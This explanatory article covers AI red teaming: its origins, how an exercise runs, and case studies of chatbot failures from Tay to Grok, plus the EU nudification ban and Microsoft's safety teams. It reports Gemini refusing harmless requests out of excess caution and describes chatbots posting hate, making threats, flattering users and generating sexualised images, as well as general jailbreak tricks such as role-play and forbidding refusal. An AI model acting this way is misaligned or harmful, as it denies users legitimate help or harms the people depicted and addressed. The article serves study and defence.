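# AI red teaming and team diversity: how organisations try to anticipate misuse

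## What red teaming is and how an exercise runs

A red team is a group whose job is to attack or challenge a system, plan or product to expose its weaknesses. AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system by people, software or both, to find harmful or exploitable behaviour before others do. Most commonly, testers type requests into a chatbot or image generator, try to make it produce something it should not, and record what worked. According to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, every major model developer claimed by 2024 to do some form of red teaming.

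A US presidential order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition leaves open which flaws count, who should take part and what should happen to the findings. They compared six publicly documented exercises. Some organisations had run one round and others several, and the goals ranged from testing for one national-security risk to finding "harmful" behaviour of any kind.

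### Origins

Red teaming was practised before it had that name. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, mention the Catholic Church's "Devil's Advocate", who from the thirteenth century argued against candidates for sainthood. They trace the colour to the Cold War, when American forces playing the enemy in war games stood in for the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it further back, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its enemy. Both accounts may be right, since the colours could come from the Prussian game and the phrase from the US military, which was using it by the 1960s.

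The armed forces came to use the term broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, counted stand-in enemies, devil's advocates and even some advisory boards as red teams, because all of them challenge the organisation that sets them up. One of its cases is a missile-defence programme that deliberately recruited people with no special knowledge of the subject. Each new group of about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees received a problem but no classified information. They used commercial software and standard machine tools to design, and often build, devices that could defeat American defences. Several of these devices went on to flight tests. The board could not tell whether the work had much effect on the missile-defence programme itself.

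The same method developed separately in computer security. In the 1960s time-sharing machines began to hold several users' programs and data in memory at once, so one user might read or damage another's work. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation close to the US military, tried to break into some of these early systems for the government. In 1972 a US Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams" had got round the security controls of existing systems every time they tried (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). The panel thought patching the holes one by one was probably futile, and proposed building security into a small core of the operating system instead.

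In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of how people might use AI to cause harm, suggested red-team exercises for AI. It also listed open questions, including what skills are needed to undermine an AI system and how to get organisations to adopt the lessons of an exercise. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it spread quickly after that.

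### What changes when the target is a generative model

A flaw in ordinary software is usually a specific mistake, such as a wrong access setting, that a small change to the code can often fix. Generative models, which produce new text, images or sound, are harder to test and repair. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that these models regularly fail in ways nobody predicted, and that the cause of a failure is often hard to work out afterwards. The same request can also produce different answers, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the model will respond safely next time. Many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool image classifiers, with little progress on stopping them. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is one of degree, because conventional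 computing also has flaws that can't be patched, including some in processor design.

The other change is in what counts as a failure. Nobody disputes the result when a tester opens a file that should have stayed locked, but people may well disagree about whether a chatbot did harm by giving a teenager dieting advice, since that depends on who is asking and what they do next. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies rarely discuss how they decide what is harmful, or whether their teams are the right people to decide it. They compare this with the early days of social media, when moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down" and companies that relied on their own employees' judgement often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced.

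### Misuse, accidents and security breaches

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of harm. An online shop that sells hardware and garden supplies plans to launch a customer-service chatbot that can answer questions about products, look up orders and issue small refunds.

Accidental harm happens to ordinary users who aren't looking for it, as when a customer asks how to get mould off a shed wall and the shop's bot recommends two products that give off poisonous fumes when mixed. Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person to cause harm, as when a fraudster has the bot write a convincing message, in the shop's own style, asking people to "confirm" their card details. A security breach happens when someone gains access to data or powers they have no right to, for example by getting the bot to reveal a stranger's home address or pay a refund the shop doesn't owe.

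The categories overlap, since someone who steals the address may well intend harm, but the fixes differ. The shop can prevent the address leak, whatever anyone types, by restricting what the bot can look up. It can't block the fraudulent message that way, because writing polite messages to customers is the bot's job. A tester who looks only at the model will miss some of these problems. Most AI products wrap a model in layers of conventional software, and Sinha and colleagues say that attackers go for the weakest link.

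Testers therefore take on different roles. Ofcom distinguishes exercises that imitate ordinary use, those that imitate people with bad intentions, and those that try to get past safety filters, for instance with misspellings or criminal slang. Microsoft's scheme for describing threats also covers users who mean no harm (Kumar, Zunger and colleagues, 2025). Many attacks depend on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. A team that looks only for clever jailbreaks can overlook accidental harm, which doesn't require one.

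### Benchmarks, audits and bug bounties

Red teaming differs from a safety benchmark, which puts a fixed list of prompts to every model and scores the answers. ML Commons, an industry and research group, released a trial version of one in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because the prompts stay the same, observers can rank models by their scores. Red teamers change their prompts as they go. If a request for a story gets a bad answer, they try more requests of that kind. They can respond to a new scam or new slang within days, but two exercises are hard to compare. Kumar and colleagues list the difference between red teaming and benchmarking among their main lessons from tests of more than 100 Microsoft products.

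Red teamers look for problems that nobody has yet written a requirement for, whereas an audit checks a product or an organisation against requirements set in advance. According to work that Feffer and colleagues cite, people who treat red teaming as an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. That is plausible, since staff who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet about what worries them.

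The line between red teaming and bug bounties is less clear. A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, whereas a red team usually works to a brief for a set period. But Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used a bounty programme to red team its AI features, giving hackers about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images to try to produce. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety staff who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

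Red teams also differ in where their members come from. An internal team consists of the developer's own employees, who know the product, can start early and can see confidential material. An external team consists of outsiders, often experts in a field such as medicine, biology or law. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give independence as another reason to use outsiders, because it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Conflicts can remain, however, because the developer often still picks the outsiders, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that early access to a model can give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

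### One exercise, from threat model to retest

Before anyone attacks the shop's chatbot, the staff write a threat model, which states who might cause harm, to whom, by what means and with what result. Ahmad and colleagues summarise this as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In one of the shop's answers, a stranger poses as a courier, gets a customer's address from the bot, and turns up at the door. Another concerns the customer with the mouldy shed. A vaguer aim, such as "see if it misbehaves", allows for unexpected findings, but testers may then concentrate on whatever is easiest to break. Feffer and colleagues found this in exercises with tight time limits, where some people kept returning to the same kind of harm because it gave quick results.

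The shop then recruits a security tester, an outside chemist and two people from its customer-service desk. Exercises at large companies take far more labour. In a hypothetical example, Ofcom estimated that it would take 12 people and 143 working days to test whether a chatbot for a social media service used mainly by children would produce content about eating disorders.

The team then needs instructions and a version of the product to attack. Good instructions cover the product and its existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to record a finding. The team can attack an early model without safeguards to see what it can do at its worst, though some of the results may be out of date by launch, or the finished product to see what customers will encounter. The shop chooses a nearly finished bot and connects it to made-up orders so that no real address can leak.

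The testers then attack the target model, the AI model under test. They ask ordinary questions and also try tricks, such as giving the model a character to play, forbidding it to refuse, or burying a request in irrelevant text. A human tester can notice when an attack partly works and develop it further. To produce more attacks, teams use automated red teaming, in which software, usually another AI model, writes and refines them. Ofcom's imaginary team starts with handwritten prompts and uses a language model to produce variations until there are 10,000, while the shop's team stops at 600.

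People called annotators decide whether each response was harmful or broke a rule, which can take judgement. Suppose the bot names two cleaning products and warns the customer never to mix them. One annotator may see this as a useful warning and another as instructions for causing harm. Software can do the first sorting, but it also makes mistakes. A developer told Ofcom that a classifier had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content. When no existing rule covers an answer, the company has to decide whether to write one, as Ahmad and colleagues describe.

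Counting follows. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that annotators or software judge to have produced a harmful response:

attack success rate = successes ÷ attempts

The shop's annotators find 18 harmful responses in 600 attempts, a rate of 3%. A breakdown of those responses is more useful than the overall rate to the people who have to fix the bot.

| What the testers imitated | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
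|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Misuse | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Security breach | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 600 | 18 | 3% |

With the same chatbot, the overall figure would have been lower if the team had asked more ordinary questions and higher if it had spent longer on breaches.

In the report, the tester records each successful exchange, the kind of harm, how serious they think it is, and why. The report goes to the people who can change the product. Microsoft describes red teaming as the first step, followed by measuring and managing the risk. The shop restricts the bot to the logged-in user's orders and adds a filter for questions about mixing chemicals. A company can also retrain the model, or delay or cancel the launch. Some companies do none of these things, and experts told Ofcom that firms eager to release a product may skip this stage entirely.

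The last step is a retest. Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major change, and Majumdar and colleagues also recommend checking that the repairs have not caused new problems. The shop's new filter, for example, also blocks customers asking which mould remover is safe on wood. OpenAI turns some of its testers' prompts into automated tests that it can rerun cheaply on later models. The shop does the same with its 600 prompts, and three succeed, a rate of 0.5%.

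That may be progress, but the bot may only have become better at blocking those 600 messages, and a fraudster will send different ones. Nobody on the team had ever investigated fraud, and they wrote to the bot only in English, so the exercise's coverage, the share of possible harms that it tested, is unknown. This raises the questions of whether it matters who is on the team and how anyone would know that the testing had worked.

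## What public chatbot failures showed about earlier testing

Failures that appear only once the public uses a product can show what earlier testing left out. Six chatbots that failed publicly between 2016 and 2026 are useful cases, though the evidence is uneven. Microsoft described its tests of two of them in some detail, while Google and xAI explained what went wrong but said little about their earlier testing.

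The table sorts the failures by what the testing seems to have missed. Grok has two rows because it failed twice, for different reasons. The sorting is a judgement, and a few cases could go under more than one heading.

| Chatbot | What happened | What went wrong beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | Users got it to post racist and sexist tweets | An attack nobody tried |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab, 2020–21) | It insulted minorities, and its developer had trained it on private messages | People nobody consulted |
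| Bing Chat (Microsoft, 2023) | It made threats and declarations of love | Conditions nobody tested: very long chats |
| Gemini (Google, 2024) | It drew Black Nazi soldiers and refused to draw white people | A correction that overshot |
| Character.AI (2024 onwards) | Families sued after teenagers came to harm | Probably conditions nobody tested: months of use by teenagers |
| Grok (xAI, July 2025) | It praised Hitler | Conditions nobody tested: new instructions in hostile threads |
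| Grok (xAI, turn of 2026) | It made sexualised images of real people | A risk that the company knew about and accepted |

### Tay and the attack nobody tried

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, intending it to learn from the people it talked to. Within 24 hours, according to Fortune (2016), pranksters had drawn it into offensive conversations and it was posting racist and sexist tweets of its own. Many of the pranksters came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. One user suggested to Tay that Jews were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted the claim as fact. Tay would also repeat whatever a user told it to, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets, found that this wasn't enough, and took Tay offline less than 16 hours after its release.

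In his apology for Tay, Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions and run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups". He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

The people in the studies were diverse, at least by Lee's account. That didn't help, probably because, as he describes them, the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". People of many ages and backgrounds who agree to try out a friendly chatbot will mostly be friendly to it. They may find that it bores older users or misunderstands slang, but they are unlikely to spend an evening trying to make it express Nazi views unless someone assigns them that task.

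Fortune noticed that Lee never explained what the oversight was. If it was the repeat function, a tester could have found the attack by typing one insult after the command. But repetition can't account for everything Tay posted, because Tay also picked up opinions from ordinary conversation. Lee's account is believable, but it leaves out the detail that would show how hard the problem was to foresee.

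Users led Tay to direct a misogynistic slur at Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already been through the organised online harassment known as Gamergate. Quinn responded that any design team that fails to ask "How could this be used to hurt someone" has failed (Techyes, 2016). Someone with Quinn's experience might well have raised the danger at the first planning meeting, but so might a security tester who had never been harassed.

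### Lee Luda and the people nobody consulted

Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, gave its chatbot Lee Luda the persona of a 20-year-old student and offered it through Facebook Messenger. More than 750,000 people used it in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reported that Lee Luda told one user it "really hates" lesbians, used a racial slur for Black people and said it also hated trans people. After complaints, Scatter Lab apologised and shut the chatbot down in January 2021.

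The bot had learned to talk from real conversations. Scatter Lab had collected them from KakaoTalk, a Korean chat service, through two other apps, one of them called Science of Love. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting personal details (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*). About 200,000 of those people were under 14, according to Verdict, and some of the training data, including names, ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub. The regulator found eight violations of the law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

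The regulator was investigating how Scatter Lab handled data, so its findings don't establish what the company had tested, but they do show that it failed to consult the people who wrote the messages. If Scatter Lab had asked even a few of them whether a chatbot could learn from their private conversations, somebody would surely have objected. A red team that only talked to Lee Luda, without asking where the training data came from, could have missed the problem, because a chatbot's answers don't show whether people agreed to the use of their messages.

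It is less clear whether the insults are evidence for a more diverse team. Lesbian, trans or disabled testers would probably have asked the bot what it thought of people like them, and quickly discovered the insults. But any tester with a list of minorities could have asked the same questions, and the answers were so blunt that anyone could have recognised them as hateful.

The dispute over the data outlasted the chatbot by years. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records a Seoul court's June 2025 judgment in a case brought by users, and an appeal against that judgment.

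### Bing Chat and very long conversations

By 2023 Microsoft was testing much more thoroughly. That February it opened Bing Chat, which combined its search engine with OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4, to a limited group of users. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the preparation. From late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI attacked the model without safeguards to see what harmful responses they could get and how people might misuse it. Experts from several disciplines then ran many rounds of attacks on the Bing application. Other testers looked for faults without simulating attacks.

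Microsoft's specialists also wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program simulating a user acted them out with Bing. GPT-4 labelled the conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those its expert linguists used. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones. Some of this work may have happened after the launch, since Microsoft last updated its description in April 2023.

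The earlier testing did not prepare Microsoft for the Bing chatbot's first week. The chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had spied on its own developers through their webcams. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. *Bing Unbound*, a round-up of the bot's early behaviour, quotes both exchanges. GeekWire reported that Roose wrote that the conversation had disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

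In its blog post *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". It suggested that this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours, and Microsoft admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people using a search engine for "social entertainment".

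That last admission probably explains more than the other two. Testers who think of a product as a search engine will ask it the kinds of questions people ask search engines, and then stop. Short tests are also practical, because a tester can try dozens of single questions in the time that one two-hour conversation takes. A team that reports its results as a share of attempts gets many more attempts from short chats.

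The outside reports fit Microsoft's account reasonably well, since Roose had been drawing the bot out about its inner desires, the sort of conversation the post describes. Microsoft's reassurance that most users would never run into the problem was less well supported. In a later post in the same series, *The new Bing & Edge*, the company limited chats to five turns per session, a turn being one question and one reply, and said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If replies count as messages, 50 messages make about 25 turns, but the trouble could begin at 15. The share of chats long enough to go wrong was therefore probably higher than 1%, and even 1% of a million conversations is 10,000.

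Microsoft also argued that a product like this can't be perfected "solely in the lab". This is partly right, because no team can imitate what people in 169 countries will do, and the waiting list did keep the number of users down while the company found and limited the fault. But the length of a conversation is easy to vary in a lab. Microsoft writes that its red teamers now come from different regions and backgrounds, which may help with other problems but would not have helped with this one if all of them had stopped after ten questions.

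Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up in the first week. These ratings gave little warning of failures, because overall ratings can be high even when a small number of conversations go badly wrong.

### Gemini and a correction that overshot

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Three weeks later, it stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people. Users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini had apparently refused to draw white people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that many people were outraged and that some considered the refusals racist.

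Earlier image generators had produced violent and sexual pictures and fake images of real people, and Google tuned Gemini to avoid these. It also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. He gave two reasons why the feature went wrong. The tuning took no account of requests where a range of people makes no sense, and over time the model became far more cautious than Google had intended, so it refused harmless requests.

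Raghavan's description of the fault matches what users saw, but it doesn't explain how the fault got past Google. He doesn't say what the company tested before launch, or whether anyone had asked for a picture of a historical person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came closer to an answer in a note to staff that promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" among other changes, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2024). The promise suggests that he thought the existing processes and tests weren't good enough.

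A test that measures only the original problem can miss a correction that goes too far. If a team checks for bias by measuring how varied the people are in a thousand pictures, a varied group of Vikings would improve the score. To catch the mistake, the team would need to pair requests where variety is welcome with requests where it is wrong, and check that the model treats them differently. The garden shop's overcautious filter needed the same kind of check.

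Raghavan's second reason was that Gemini grew more cautious over time. If so, by launch it might have failed a test that it had passed early in development.

Gemini produced these pictures without anyone attacking it. The case also complicates the view that diversity is a simple remedy, because Google made the mistake while trying to serve a diverse public. A historian on the team might have asked for a medieval king during testing, but so might a colleague from another department who was casually trying the tool.

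### Character.AI and months of use by teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and some users come back to the same one every day. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases.

The company first added safeguards, such as a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, and later a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Its reasons included questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers even when the content filters work perfectly.

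This problem is harder to find in testing than Bing Chat's, which a patient tester could have found in an afternoon. An annotator who reads one affectionate reply from a chatbot may find nothing wrong with it. Any harm may come from a lonely 14-year-old receiving thousands of such replies and no longer talking to anyone else. Red teamers can't easily reproduce that situation, and adults can't respond as a 14-year-old would. Interviews with young users and their parents, or a study that follows them for several months, would have a better chance of detecting the harm. Some of the families' complaints involved problems that were easier to test for. Garcia's suit also described sexual messages to a child, which an ordinary test with a teenager's account could have found.

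In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Settling avoided a trial that might have revealed what Character.AI had tested before it opened the app to 13-year-olds. Without that evidence it is hard to say whether the company overlooked the risk to teenagers or knew about it and carried on.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and an untested update

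Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies that evening.

xAI later published an unusually specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought some old instructions back into use. They told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a thread full of hatred, a bot with these instructions joined in. Staff identified the lines responsible through a series of experiments, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions to see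 what changed.

xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, which would take it to 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. Eastern. This is consistent with PolitiFact's report that Grok's account described its earlier posts as an "unacceptable error" at about 6 p.m. Eastern.

Musk gave a different explanation from xAI's, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the blame on the people who provoked it. But Engadget notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting. xAI's explanation can account for this better, because a bot that copies the tone of a whole thread may say things the person addressing it never asked for.

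The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation flimsy. It notes that the new instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had good evidence for them, and told it to assume that the media were biased. Musk had also said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". The Decoder concludes that the episode came from Musk's attempts to build his politics into the model. Both accounts could be true. The old instructions may well have set off the posts on 8 July, but somebody at xAI had written them because they wanted a chatbot that offended people.

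xAI ran all the experiments it describes after the posts appeared. A few hours of testing the updated bot beforehand in some of X's nastier threads would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. Ofcom's advice to test again after every major change applies here, but a company first has to recognise that a change is major, and this one consisted of a few sentences. OpenAI had a related problem that April, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

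### Grok's sexualised images and a known risk

Grok's second failure was in its image-editing feature, which let users put a real person in a photograph into a bikini or underwear with a short text command. Around the start of 2026, users did this on an enormous scale, and the results included images of children.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days (MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026)). From this sample, the group estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including some 23,000 of children (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

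According to *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the centre did not look at the original photographs or the requests, and could not tell who had consented. The total may therefore include pictures that adults made of themselves. The number for children would be appalling even if it were much lower, but it is less precise than it looks. If 23,000 out of 4.6 million images showed children, the sample would have contained only about a hundred of them.

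xAI admitted "lapses in safeguards" and said that it was urgently fixing them (The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*). It restricted the feature in steps. By mid-January it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, for paying users as well as everyone else, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. Engadget found that the separate Grok app reportedly still did it.

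Reporting by the Washington Post contradicts the idea that xAI's failures were accidental lapses. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* found that xAI had embraced sexual material to attract users and had ignored internal warnings. Months before the scandal, the company had asked staff who worked on training data to sign a waiver agreeing to deal with such content. Heise's *Media report*, which summarises the investigation, adds that safety teams at X had repeatedly told managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen people in similar jobs.

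Much of this account comes from insiders, and little of it comes from xAI or Musk, who did not respond when The New York Times (2026) asked about the images. But other evidence supports it. "Nudifying" apps already existed, so it was easy to predict how people would use an image editor on a large social network. Blocking such requests was also possible. When WIRED later tried a set of problematic prompts, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them all, while Gemini refused one and carried out another (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). Sexualised videos and images of famous women were still available through Grok months after xAI had promised to act.

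If the Post's account is right, better testing would have changed little, because the staff responsible for foreseeing this misuse had warned managers about it and been ignored. A larger or more diverse red team could have added more warnings, perhaps more vivid ones, but they would have gone to the same managers.

### Whether the EU ban was a response to Grok

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Newspapers usually describe the ban as a response to Grok, and the record mostly supports that description.

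The order of events is good evidence that the Grok scandal prompted the push for an EU ban on AI nudity apps. When the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal, it did not include a ban. On 15 January 2026, after the backlash over Grok, 57 members of the European Parliament called for one, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Bertuzzi's *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (2026) reported that by early February the governments of Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among those in favour, "prompted by the Grok scandal". The Council, which represents the governments, added a ban to its version of the amendments on 13 March, and two parliamentary committees backed one five days later. Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus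 on AI* (2026) sets out these stages. When the full Parliament voted that month, Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) also traced the amendment to Grok.

The idea of a ban predated the recent scandals. Renew Europe (2026), the liberal group in the Parliament, said it had called for one in a policy paper the previous year, and that the scandals had "intensified" the demand. Michael McNamara, one of the politicians who steered the law through Parliament, also insisted that it was about more than Grok, according to Eunews.

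Second, the law never cites Grok as a reason. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers only to "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of systems that generate such material. Laws seldom name the company that prompted them, so the omission is little evidence against Grok's influence. The fairest reading is that the Grok case led lawmakers to turn an existing demand into law within months.

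That law affects testing because it requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get round their safeguards, and to correct the misuse that people report to them. It covers tools made to undress people in images, and also general-purpose image generators if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company in xAI's position would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen misuse its own staff had warned about.

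Testing for this kind of misuse creates a legal problem, because a red teamer who succeeds in producing an image of child abuse has produced illegal material. The preamble addresses this by allowing red teaming to check compliance with the ban where national law provides a defence. Enforcement may be delayed. A week before the ban began to apply, 81 members of the Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

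## How companies set up red teams and safety functions

A company's safety function consists of the teams, rules and powers it uses to test its AI products, decide on their release and respond to failures. Its strength depends partly on its size, and at least as much on who can overrule whom. For example, staff reportedly warned xAI's managers about Grok but apparently had no power to stop the product.

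Large companies tend to split the work among several bodies. An advisory committee advises senior managers on hard cases, who are free to ignore its advice. A policy office writes the rules for product teams and checks whether they follow them. The red team attacks the products and reports what it finds. A response team takes over when something goes wrong in use, finds the cause and contains the damage. The power to stop a launch usually lies with the chief executive or a committee of the board.

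The owner of the garden shop could do all of these jobs alone. In a company with dozens of AI products, a red team may find a serious flaw in a product that another team built and an executive several levels up has promised to release next week.

### Microsoft's committee and its policy office

Microsoft's first step was to set up a committee, Aether (short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research"), to advise its senior leadership. Microsoft dates the committee to 2016, while IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* gives 2017. According to IT Pro, the committee's members came from engineering, sales and research, with one from the office of Microsoft's chief economist, and it could not make or enforce policy.

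Microsoft still took the committee's advice seriously enough to give up paying work. Aether set up a review of "sensitive uses" of AI, including those that might infringe people's basic rights, deny them a service such as a loan, or harm them physically or psychologically. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, says in *Aether Committee Microsoft* that these reviews led the company to turn down some customers' projects and limit others.

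Sources also disagree about whether Microsoft created its policy office, the Office of Responsible AI, in 2018 (IT Pro) or 2019 (Horvitz). The later date is more likely, because Horvitz was closer to the events and IT Pro reports that Natasha Crampton had run the office since July 2019, without naming an earlier head. The office took over the sensitive-use reviews and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. When IT Pro interviewed Crampton, Microsoft had been trialling the standard for about five months, and she expected it to reach the whole company in 2021, five years after Tay.

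Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversee the company's Responsible AI Council. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks of their products.

Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew from 350 to 400 people in 2023, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). Some of the additional 50 were existing employees. More than half of the staff worked on responsible AI full-time, and this group of over 200 was large by the industry's standards.

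### The AI Red Team

The fullest account of Microsoft's AI Red Team is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025). They write that Microsoft officially established the team in 2018 and that it grew out of the company's existing red teaming. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models, such as classifiers. From 2021, a growing share of its work concerned harmful content. The team works with the Office of Responsible AI to define what counts as harmful, so the policy office helps set the standard by which the team judges products.

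By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations since 2021, covering over 100 products. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports a newer Microsoft figure of 67 operations in 2024 alone. If Microsoft counted operations the same way both times, most of those carried out by that October probably took place in 2024. Testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that automates parts of an attack. The team has also sought outside help through an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, announced in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

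These figures measure the red team's activity, but not how many flaws it found or how many were fixed. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team is responsible only for identifying risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them.

Two of the team's findings illustrate why Microsoft might divide the work this way. In one operation, the testers found that a video-processing application had an outdated component that an attacker could have used to gain wider access to the system. The application's engineers could replace it. In another, a model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared inside a picture. The likely remedy was more safety training, a job for the people who train the model. A red team that tried to make such repairs itself would need the skills of every product group and would end up testing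 its own work.

The disadvantage is that the people responsible for fixing a problem may put it off. Microsoft recommends "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair, so the testers at least return to check whether the product has improved. But in the division of labour that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the red team has no stated power to hold back a product whose developers have done too little.

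### How much Microsoft's system owes to Tay

IT Pro traces Microsoft's AI policies to the failure of its chatbot Tay, which it calls a wake-up call for a company that had few internal processes for AI at the time. It also describes an article by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as the origin of the later policies. Nadella published the article, about how AI and people could work together, about three months after Microsoft withdrew Tay.

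The order of events makes some influence plausible, and such a public embarrassment probably played some part. But the journalist draws this connection, and Crampton does not mention Tay when she explains the office's purpose in the remarks that IT Pro quotes.

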